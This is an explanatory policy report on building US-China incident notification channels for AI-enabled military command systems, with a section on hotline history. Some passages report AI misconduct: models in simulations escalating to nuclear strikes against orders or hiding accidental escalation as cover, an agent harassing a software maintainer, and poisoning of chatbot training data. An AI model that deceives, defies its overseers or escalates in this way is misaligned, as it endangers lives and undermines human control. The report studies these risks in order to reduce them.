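# Incident notification channels for AI-enabled military command systems

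## What is an incident notification channel, and why might military AI need one?

An incident notification channel is an agreed way, with named contacts and set procedures, for one state to tell another about an accident or malfunction that the other might notice and misread. Rival states already have such channels for nuclear weapons, missile launches and encounters at sea. Researchers and officials are now discussing one for artificial intelligence, including the software military commanders use to follow events and direct their forces. If that software malfunctions, a rival may see ships or aircraft behaving strangely, have no way to know that a fault was the cause, and respond as if it were under attack.

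Such a channel would operate at working level, run by duty officers, officials and technical staff rather than presidents or defence ministers. They would send a first notice with the bare facts, and a follow-up with the explanation once one is available.

### Command and control, and where AI sits in it

Command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which commanders understand a situation and direct forces. It includes the radar operator's report, the map on the headquarters screen, the officer with authority to turn a ship around and the radio link that carries the order. A decision-support system is software within command and control that combines data from many sensors into one picture, ranks possible targets or proposes a course of action that a human commander can accept, change or reject.

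The part that serves nuclear forces is called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, distinguishes NC3 from nuclear command and control. In US doctrine, nuclear command and control is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from planning and monitoring to making decisions and giving orders. NC3 is the means of exercising that authority, including facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. It is hard to define exactly where NC3 ends, because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and a much larger number of ordinary sensors and networks feed into nuclear systems or could do so.

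NC3 has used older forms of AI since the Cold War. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, describes these as rule-based programs, which work well when inputs are predictable and badly when they are not. Today's deep-learning models learn patterns from data, and nobody can readily trace how they reach a given output. In September 2025, Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI, presumably the modern kind, directly into NC3. But he thought it "all but certain" that AI would enter neighbouring systems, and warned that nuclear decision-makers might not know that AI had shaped the information they received. A fault in a conventional system could therefore affect nuclear decisions.

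### What is in service and what is still on trial

The best-documented system in service is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes how it works, drawing on Palantir's public demonstrations. Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition models find and classify objects. They mark possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. A component called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes which weapons platform and munition to assign to each target. An error in identifying objects can therefore carry over into the weapon recommendations.

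US forces clearly used Maven on a large scale during the 2026 war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, and its use grew quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports figures that two Pentagon officials gave in September. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. According to Tom's Hardware, another official said the system could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. All of these numbers come from people with a programme to promote, and the user totals probably measure different things: Tom's Hardware counted just over 20,000 active users in March.

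Maven is no longer only a targeting tool. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports Stanley as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, force readiness and simulation among its newer uses. As more commands work from one shared picture, a single error in it can affect more of them.

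The evidence on China is thinner, and much of it comes from Chinese state media or procurement papers. According to DefenseScoop's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's annual report on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), Beijing kept investing in military AI in 2024, including for uncrewed systems and decision-making assistance. The closest example to a fielded command system is on the frigate Qinzhou. *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (Military Times, 2026) reports that an official Chinese military website announced in March that the navy was enhancing the ship with an algorithm to reveal blind spots during air defence. The claim comes without independent confirmation. *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* (The Decoder) reports that PLA officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields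 and model an enemy's behaviour, though this is preparation for command rather than command itself.

Drone swarms are somewhere between trial and service. In 2024 China's state broadcaster showed Swarm 1, a truck that can launch up to 48 fixed-wing drones, and claimed that several trucks together could launch as many as 200, which would then split up to scout, strike or deceive (Hindustan Times, *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*). In March 2026 it showed a newer system, Atlas, which has a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. A television demonstration does not establish that ordinary units have the equipment. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reported on an article in which the research institute of CETC, a Chinese electronics group, cautioned that hundreds of drones in the air together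 may look impressive without being effective in combat.

The PLA's own requests for proposals are the richest source on what it would like to have. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on more than 9,000 public requests from 2023 and 2024. Some sought software to fuse intelligence from several sources by target location, others sought support for targeting decisions, and one sought a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites another request, for a command system for groups of uncrewed vehicles that would use the Chinese language model DeepSeek. Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which points to prototypes.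 They are therefore much better evidence of the PLA's intentions than of what its units operate today.

Both governments say that a human stays in charge. According to War on the Rocks, the PLA's official newspaper repeatedly states that machines may sort data and draft options, while authority and responsibility rest with the commander. US policy requires that autonomous weapons allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force. These assurances are useful, but they do not solve the problem. Shanahan points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which he expects to be worst when time is short and the situation is unclear.

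### How a fault becomes an international danger

A software error inside a headquarters is a domestic matter until it causes something that another state can observe, such as an aircraft changing course or a missile unit leaving its base. The observers can see the movement, but they cannot read the software log or hear the discussion in the control room. They have to infer intent from behaviour, and officers responsible for the safety of a ship have reason to assume the worst.

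AI can make this problem worse in several ways. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) of Peking University argues that it may compress the time for decisions, and that opaque algorithms or unreliable data may mislead the people who rely on them. He sees the risk growing from single weapons up to the command of a whole theatre, where an isolated incident could become a confrontation before commanders regain control of it. The observing side may also be running decision-support software, which would then take in the misread movement as part of its own assessment. Probasco and colleagues similarly worry that reliance on AI to interpret world events could upset established ways of signalling and controlling escalation.

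In 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellite system, Oko, malfunctioned and indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer monitoring it, knew the system was new and discounted the alert. In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) notes that Petrov had only one alarm to assess and enough time to question it, and asks what he would have done with dozens of high-confidence alerts from a modern system.

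The 1983 case is only a partial parallel, because the fault lay with the state that believed it was under attack. Washington had launched nothing, so it had nothing to report. At most, a channel would have let Moscow ask whether an attack was under way. With AI in command systems, the fault may instead lie with the state that appears to be attacking, and its operators may know within moments that something is wrong. A notification channel would let them pass on that information, which is what the other side most needs.

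Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, argues that even rigorous testing will not reveal everything an autonomous system may do in conditions it has not encountered before, and that competition may cut the testing short. The two countries therefore also need a way to contain incidents once they happen. He suggests an AI accord modeled on the US-Soviet hotline of 1963 and a 1971 agreement on communicating about nuclear accidents. It could also oblige each side to announce major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. In his civilian example, an advanced AI system in a third country starts accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. In his military example, an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and US officers want the PLA to know that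 its actions are unintended.

The argument for treating AI incidents separately is that operators may be unable to explain them. A crew with a jammed rudder knows what has happened, but operators whose software has issued a strange order may know only that the order was wrong, and they may be unable to rule out that the same software is about to do it again elsewhere. Qi therefore wants the channel to establish only whether an anomaly is real, contained, faked or spreading, without trying to settle the crisis or assign blame. Whether AI needs its own channel is open to question, since warships and aircraft have always had accidents and Shanahan himself allows that some of AI's effects may differ little from those of earlier technology. Ruhl would be satisfied with an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines.

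### Hotlines, databases and arms control

Ruhl uses the term "hotline" loosely. Strictly, a hotline is a direct link between leaders or defence chiefs for use in a crisis. In his swarm example, one military only needs to tell another that a machine has gone astray. The watch officer knows more about that than any president, and a call from a president might itself suggest something more serious. Leaders would still need their own line in case the working-level notice fails to reassure the other side.

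An incident database serves a different purpose from a notification channel. The public AI Incident Database has thousands of entries, which Ruhl takes as a sign that serious accidents are only a matter of time. It collects failures so that people can learn from them. Companies and regulators keep their own records for similar reasons, or to decide who must fix what. Such records can be useful months after the event, because their readers are not deciding whether to open fire.

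An incident notification channel carries fewer obligations than arms control, which limits what states may build or deploy and often includes some means of checking that they comply. In September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to form a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI. Lonergan (2026) observes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that such arrangements would not restrain AI development in either country or alter the balance between them, and that they have no enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to try to be more transparent to each other. Governments give up no capability by joining, which makes agreement easier to reach, but they also face no penalty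 under the arrangement for staying silent or lying about an incident.

### An invented case: the drones and the destroyer

The following scenario is invented. It adapts Ruhl's scenario of a malfunctioning drone swarm but moves the fault from the drones to the command software. The two countries' roles are interchangeable.

Eight unarmed US surveillance drones are patrolling the South China Sea at night. A headquarters ashore directs them with a decision-support system that is allowed to adjust patrol routes without asking for approval each time. The software mistakes a Chinese destroyer's track for that of a cargo ship on its watch list and orders the drones to close in. All eight turn together. They are 40 kilometres from the destroyer and flying at 200 kilometres an hour, so they will be overhead in twelve minutes. Within the first minute, an operator notices that nobody ordered the new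 route. The watch team begins to recall the drones but does not yet know whether all of them will respond or why the software changed the route.

The officers on the destroyer see eight aircraft turn at the same moment and head straight for them. Their radar shows height, speed and course, but not that the drones carry cameras and no explosives, that the turn was a mistake, or that people ashore are already trying to undo it. The American watch team could tell them all of this, but it has only about eleven minutes, or less if the captain decides not to wait until the drones are overhead.

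## Which malfunctions and surprising behaviour should trigger a notice?

The officers in the drone scenario have an easy decision because eight aircraft are heading for a foreign warship without orders. Most faults in a command system are much less serious. For example, software mislabels a truck, an analyst corrects it, and no foreign government has reason to care. A notification agreement therefore needs a trigger, a rule duty officers can use to decide which events to report. The best starting point is probably what the other state could see and might take for a deliberate act. The technical cause is less useful because operators may not know it in the first minutes.

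### What the other state would see

When software gives an object the wrong label (misclassification), the error stays inside the command system until a person or another program acts on it. The same error can be trivial in one headquarters and dangerous in another, depending on whether it leads a commander to move a ship or switch on a targeting radar.

Bad inputs, whether from a broken sensor or tampered data, are harder to catch. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, warn that an adversary could falsify the datasets behind an AI system or break into the data flowing into it. The victim may not notice. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe a civilian case in which a network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence planted disinformation where AI developers would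 collect it as training data. An audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them.

After tampering, the victim also has to consider who did it. If the recipient of the notice is responsible, sending it would reveal that the victim has found the intrusion. If a third party did it to provoke a conflict between the two governments, both gain from talking.

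Operators may also trust a wrong output and act on it. The other state then sees ordinary forces carrying out an ordinary order. The automation bias that Shanahan describes is one way this happens, but the evidence is mixed. In a tabletop exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran, players had more confidence in advice from people than in advice from machines. An officer who distrusts the software may ignore a correct warning, which also looks like a decision from abroad. A trigger that mentions only "AI malfunctions" could miss both cases, because a person formally made the choice.

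Other failures are visible as soon as they happen. An AI agent, a system that pursues a task through a series of its own actions, may exceed its instructions. Gomez and colleagues include the case of a coding agent that researched and publicly targeted a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its proposed change. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or its underlying model. Similarly, a military agent ordered to map a rival's radar coverage might go on to probe the radar's computer network, which the rival would see simply as an intrusion.

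A system can also behave correctly in a way its commander did not foresee. Suppose an officer tells a planning system to keep track of a foreign submarine without limiting the means, and the system sends every patrol aircraft in the region. Nothing is broken, so a report of a malfunction would be false. A trigger that covers any significant action the command did not intend would include this case without requiring anyone to call it a fault.

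The most awkward case is two automated systems reacting to each other, because each government sees only half of the exchange. Suppose each side's software moves its patrol boats closer whenever the other side's boats approach. Each headquarters sees the rival closing in but finds only reasonable responses in its own logs, so neither has an error to report. To catch this, a trigger would have to be based on a pattern, such as several moves in a row that no officer ordered.

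### What simulated crises have found

Much of the evidence on how AI might surprise its users in a crisis comes from simulations in which language models play national leaders or advise them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), an early example, had five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations. Their options ranged from trade deals to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model worked out the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, though peaceful actions remained more common and violent or nuclear ones were rare outliers. It also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models,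 some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes what is probably the most useful simulation for designing a notification channel. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match it. They picked from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only once because a model chose it. No model ever picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

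GPT-5.2 would have surprised a commander who had tested it only without a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 is a first limited nuclear strike and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, the median of GPT-5.2's highest scores was 175, and it lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, the median rose to 900 and it won three-quarters of its games. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because the stories also differed.

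The opponent also mattered. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening major cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. These are single games, so they prove little about the models. But they suggest that a military cannot learn how its system will behave against a rival's by testing its own system alone.

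Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model took an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance, depending on how risky the model had judged the situation, that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident. It could reveal this in its public statement, and its prompt mentioned that option. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games, but no model told its opponent that the escalation was unintended. The opponents attributed the accidents to aggression or bad character. One model reasoned that its accident might give it cover for a deliberate nuclear move. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen a lower action and an accident raised it to that level.

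The rules of the game awarded territory to whichever side escalated further, and the victory conditions gave no credit for calming an opponent. The players also had no separate channel for notices. They had only a public statement, which reached the other side a turn later from a rival with a record of bluffing. The result therefore doesn't show that AI systems conceal accidents by nature, and Payne leaves open whether the models treated ambiguity as an advantage or were just poor at this kind of communication. Still, it is a good reason not to let the software decide whether to send a notice. It also illustrates how an unexplained accident looks to the other side.

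*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) later tested the consistency of eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios by international relations experts. It varied which state the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers. The combined share of threats and use averaged 31% across all models when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States.

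When asked each crisis question five times, the same model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the questions. On 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This variation makes it hard to tell whether a strange recommendation is an incident. Running the system again would not settle the matter, because a normal second answer would not show that the fault had gone, or that there had ever been one. Some of the variation comes from randomness allowed by the test settings, which a military might reduce.

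None of this measures how fielded systems behave. Jensen and colleagues used single multiple-choice questions whose options did not include signalling privately to the other side or asking for more information, so no model could have recommended sending a notice. They had no human answers for comparison, though they cite an earlier US-China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Jensen and colleagues also warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare version they tested. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models soon. The studies concern language models giving advice or playing leaders, while the fault in the drone scenario is in software that identifies ships and plans routes.

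The simulations cannot be used to estimate failure rates either. Payne set the odds of an accident, so his 46 accident turns are evidence of how models handled accidents but not of how often a real command system will have one.

### Triggers in existing agreements and proposals

The closest precedent between military rivals is the Accidents Measures Agreement (formally the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971. Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Article 3 imposes the same duty when missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications,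 if this could create a risk of nuclear war. For other unexplained nuclear incidents, Article 5 requires each side only to act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely, and allows it to send or request information if it thinks the danger of war warrants it.

Much of this would carry over to AI. The word "unexplained" lets a government report an event before it knows the cause, and nobody has to have been hurt. Article 3 also describes a case close to the Soviet false alarm of 1983, which a test of visibility would miss. Other countries cannot see a false alarm inside a warning system, but the government that receives it may act on it, so the other side has good reason to want to know.

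The agreement's threshold is weak because each side judges for itself, under pressure, whether an event "could create a risk" of nuclear war, and a cautious official can nearly always answer no. The agreement is also too narrow to cover incidents such as unarmed drones flying at a destroyer, which involve no nuclear weapon or warning system.

The International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind the members of the World Health Organization (WHO), have a more practical threshold. They address a similar problem, since a government may see an outbreak before anyone else does and prefer to keep quiet. An annex contains a flow chart for deciding when to notify the WHO. A government must always report even a single case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. It must report any other event that meets at least two of four criteria: the impact on public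 health is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread across borders, or there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.

Officials can work through this without a full diagnosis. They also don't need to decide who is to blame, since, as Gomez and colleagues note, the regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. A military version might have a short list of events that always require a notice, such as an unordered weapon release near another state's forces, loss of control over an armed vehicle outside national territory, or signs of tampering with a missile-warning system. For other events, a duty officer could ask whether the event was unordered, whether it could look hostile and whether it is still going on. These other events would probably also have to be visible to the other side to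 require a notice. Otherwise, a persistent bug in a headquarters database could trigger a notice to a rival that had no means of detecting it.

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of IAPS, an AI policy research institute, define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused. The event must also endanger life or property so seriously that it calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems such as model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes from what a system's training data reflected. Karson and Koh would also use other mechanisms for clearly adversarial incidents that officials attribute to a state. They call their recommendations provisional.

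Karson and Koh are mostly thinking of events such as the theft of a powerful model, or a compromised system attacking infrastructure in several countries. For military command, their threshold looks too high. In the drone scenario, nobody has been hurt yet, and the Chinese side only needs to have one captain wait. Excluding drift makes more sense, since there is no particular moment to send the notice. But drift can still end in an incident. A system that gets slowly worse at telling fishing boats from patrol vessels may one day send a warship after the wrong one. The warship's movement would then warrant a notice, while the drift itself could wait for a routine meeting between experts.

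Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria, to be applied in order, and tested them on ten incidents. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, and whether a near miss has exposed a wider weakness. Three kinds of event require immediate escalation even before anyone confirms harm: an AI system helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control. Five of the ten incidents qualified for international escalation, two for a lesser alert, and three for neither.

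One of the discarded incidents was the Israeli armed forces' reported use of two AI systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to identify targets. The researchers did not themselves propose excluding military cases, but their criteria follow the exemptions in existing regulation, which removed this case at the second step. A military channel that copied its trigger from civilian AI law could therefore exclude the events it was meant to cover.

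The study found four gaps in current rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53. The rules usually apply only after harm is confirmed. They assess incidents one at a time, so they miss small events that add up. Some of their thresholds are legal concepts that nobody can test against available data. They are also written for incidents with a beginning and an end, so they miss continuing harms. The authors acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every risk, and that other assessors might have judged some of the incidents differently.

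Each gap has a military counterpart. If a swarm turns towards the ship but turns back before reaching it, nobody is harmed, but the first turn still needs explaining. Five odd route changes in five weeks may each look trivial but together suggest a recurring software fault. A duty officer would find the criterion "could create a risk of nuclear war" as hard to test as anything in European law. Drift is the obvious continuing problem. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such problems against an agreed tolerance and reporting an abnormal change, but that requires a baseline, and rival militaries are unlikely to share the data for one.

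### Weighing a notice against silence

Behind all these triggers lies a comparison between the benefit of a notice and its cost. A government should notify if the fall in the probability of misreading, multiplied by the loss from misreading, exceeds the cost of disclosure:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the probability that the other side misreads the event without a notice, p₁ is the probability that it does so with one, L is the loss if it misreads the event, and C is the downside of disclosure, including what the notice reveals about the sender's weaknesses.

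In an invented example, a notice would cut the probability of misreading from 5% to 1%, the loss from a misreading would be 1,000 and the loss from disclosure would be 10. The benefit of the notice is 0.04 × 1,000, or 40, which is more than 10, so the government should notify. If the event is barely noticeable and a notice would cut the probability only from 0.1% to 0.05%, the benefit is 0.0005 × 1,000, or 0.5, so the government should stay silent. With these losses, a notice breaks even when it cuts the probability of misreading by one percentage point.

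The two probabilities are hard to estimate because they describe what officers in another country will believe, and there are too few comparable incidents to count how often those officers have been wrong. The fall in probability also depends on whether they believe the notice. The probability can rise instead if the notice draws attention to something they had missed or makes them wonder what else is wrong. This risk is the main argument for making visibility a condition in most cases, because when the other side has seen nothing, p₀ is already close to zero and a notice can do little to reduce it.

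The loss is just as uncertain, because it can range from a damaged drone to a nuclear war. Raising it from 1,000 to 100,000 in the second example increases the benefit to 50, which reverses the answer. An official who thinks mainly about the worst case will therefore want to report almost everything, while one who thinks about the likely case will report very little, and both can claim to be following the rule. A watch team with eleven minutes to spare also won't stop to estimate four numbers. The calculation is more useful to negotiators, who can work through typical cases in advance and turn the results into a short list and a few yes-or-no questions.

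Setting the threshold low as a precaution would produce too many notices. US officials claimed that Maven helped forces strike about 340 targets a day during the war with Iran. If an illustrative 1% of those strikes had rested on a misclassification, a duty to report every misclassification would have produced three or four notices a day from a single system.

Sending too many notices also makes each one less valuable. In the first example, a notice was worth 40 because it cut the probability of misreading by four percentage points. Suppose that, after months of trivial messages, the officers who receive the notices take only one in four seriously. The average reduction is then one point and the benefit falls to 10, which only equals the harm from disclosure, so even a serious notice is no longer clearly worth sending.

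If a channel is rarely used, the staff at both ends get out of practice. Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges for this reason. Those exchanges could cover minor faults and slow drift on a fixed schedule, so that urgent notices stay rare enough for the officer on duty to stop and read them.

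## Which crisis channels already exist, and how have they performed?

The United States has had a crisis line to Moscow since 1963 and one to Beijing since 1998, and European states have agreed rules for questioning each other about unusual troop movements. The history of these channels can be used to check the claim that regular use keeps a channel working. The lines to Moscow have mostly stayed open, even during the war in Ukraine. Chinese officials have usually not answered during the worst crises with the United States.

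### The Washington-Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and Premier Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, which sometimes delayed messages by many hours. They then quickly agreed on a direct link (Miller, 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). The United States proposed one that December, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. The teletype link carried typed text rather than speech. The two governments later added satellites, fax machines and, in 2008, email.

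The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) set the line aside for emergencies. Each government had to keep it working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The Pentagon ran the American end, according to the Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977). Its teams worked eight-hour shifts. A non-commissioned officer looked after the equipment, and an officer fluent in Russian translated. They tested the line every hour, sometimes with passages from Shakespeare or Mark Twain.

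US and Soviet leaders mostly used the hotline when a war between other countries threatened to draw them in. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 they exchanged 20 messages, and President Johnson tried to assure Moscow that he too wanted a ceasefire. But as Israeli forces advanced in Syria, Premier Kosygin warned over the hotline of a clash that could end in "grave catastrophe", and Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. In 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger sent Moscow a hotline message "to keep up the pressure". Miller concludes that the hotline is only a conduit and can carry threats as easily as reassurance. His history includes no notice of an accident, so it is weak evidence about how one would be received.

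### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The NRRCs are much closer to what a working-level AI channel would look like. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) traces them to a 1983 proposal by a group that US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner set up. The group recommended centres that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock, help manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine. The agreement of September 1987 was more modest. It created two offices, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry, that pass on the notices other treaties require.

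The American staff translate each incoming message immediately and forward it to the agencies concerned. They also test the line with their Russian counterparts every two hours. Nearly all the traffic is routine. In 2022 the American centre sent 1,182 notices under New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891. It sent two service and miscellaneous messages that year and received ten.

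NRRC staff occasionally send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, US forces moved to DEFCON 3, a raised level of alert, and the US government needed to tell Moscow that Russia was not the reason. The Pentagon's own link was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent the message through the NRRC. The channel worked at a time when the two presidents could not talk. According to *To the Point of Failure* (Walker and Wehsener, 2022), President Putin, worried about the alert, had tried to reach President Bush, but the White House was struggling to contact Air Force One.

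This is the best precedent for an AI notice, because one government told another that an alarming military move was not aimed at it. But it was an easy case, because anyone with a television could see why US forces had gone on alert. The officers on the destroyer in the drone scenario would have no independent sign of a software fault.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with an incident in 1995, when Russia's early-warning system detected a research rocket launched by Norwegian scientists. The Norwegians had told the Russian foreign ministry beforehand, but for reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the defence ministry or the radar crews. President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice through the Russian NRRC would have reached the right people.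 That is plausible because the centre is inside the defence ministry, though nobody can test it.

They also acknowledge that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented a nuclear crisis. A count of messages can show that the line works, but not that it led anyone to make a better decision. Gottemoeller was the chief US negotiator of New START, and much of the paper's information comes from the American centre's director, which are reasons for some caution about its favourable verdict.

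The centres' endurance is easier to document. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, but the United States kept sending notices voluntarily until June. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, writing that October, both sides were still committed to announcing ballistic missile launches through the centres, and their technicians were exchanging test messages several times a day.

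### The cyber arrangements of 2013

In June 2013 the United States and Russia extended these arrangements to cyber incidents. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three channels. The two countries' computer emergency response teams would exchange technical details of malware that seemed to come from the other's territory. The NRRCs would carry formal questions about incidents serious enough to concern the government. In a crisis, a secure voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

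The best-known use of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC) link came during the 2016 US presidential election, after American agencies had accused Russia of hacking political organisations. According to NBC News, the United States used the link on 31 October to warn Russia that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace. The press called the link the "Red Phone", but it works by email. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which later investigated Russian interference, knew of eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, of which only three had any substance. The United States supplied technical information about the intrusions. Russia denied any connection with them and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity.

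Washington used this channel even though President Obama had already warned Putin in person in September. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that doing so addressed a frequent Russian complaint that the US was not using the official channels. An official quoted by Lawfare said that the choice of channel "was part of the messaging". The warning's effect is unclear. Even the officials who sent it were not ready to claim that it had deterred Russia, according to Wiener Zeitung's *In confronting a meddling Russia, deterrence should come before detente*.

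The technology worked, and Moscow replied. But Washington was accusing Russia of a deliberate operation, which gave Moscow a strong reason to deny it. The episode therefore doesn't show how a government would respond if a rival admitted its own fault. It does suggest a danger for a channel for AI incidents, because if governments also use it to make accusations, the staff who receive a notice may start to expect an accusation.

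### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document is a set of confidence-building measures among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States, Russia and Ukraine. Its chapter on risk reduction has one procedure for unusual military activities and another for hazardous incidents of a military nature. The second is similar in purpose to a notice about an AI malfunction, since states are supposed to use it to report and clarify accidents that others might misunderstand.

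The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) describes a procedure for unusual military activities. A concerned state can ask another to explain why its forces are operating unexpectedly outside their normal peacetime locations. The other state must reply within 48 hours. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the concerned state can request a meeting.

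Ukraine used the Vienna Document to question Russia in April 2021, when Russian forces were gathering near its border and in Crimea. The encyclopedia article *Vienna Document* recounts that Russia did not answer the questions or attend the meeting that Ukraine requested. The American, German, French and Polish missions called the absence "unhelpful", but the document gave them no way to do more. Russia did not abandon the whole document, and in late 2021 its officers inspected Latvian forces in Latvia under the same rules. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

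States also kept filing many of their other routine notices, even though the procedure designed for a crisis had failed. In 2022, the American NRRC received 1,561 notices under the Vienna Document from all participating states, more than in either of the previous two years.

Russia had no accident to explain, and no notification procedure can make a government reveal an attack it is preparing, so this case does not show that incident channels are useless. The deadline let Ukraine point to a definite failure within two days, when Moscow could otherwise have claimed for weeks that a reply was on its way. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto proposes drawing on the document for measures on military AI. Governments that do so would be wise to copy the deadline without expecting it to compel an answer.

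### The American lines to Beijing

The United States and China have signed many agreements of this kind, listed in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). In January 1998 they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), and in April they announced a secure telephone line between their presidents. The Defense Telephone Link (DTL) followed in 2008, after years of talks, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. The two governments added two memoranda on military activities and encounters in 2014, a hotline on cybercrime in 2016 and a working group on crisis communications in 2020.

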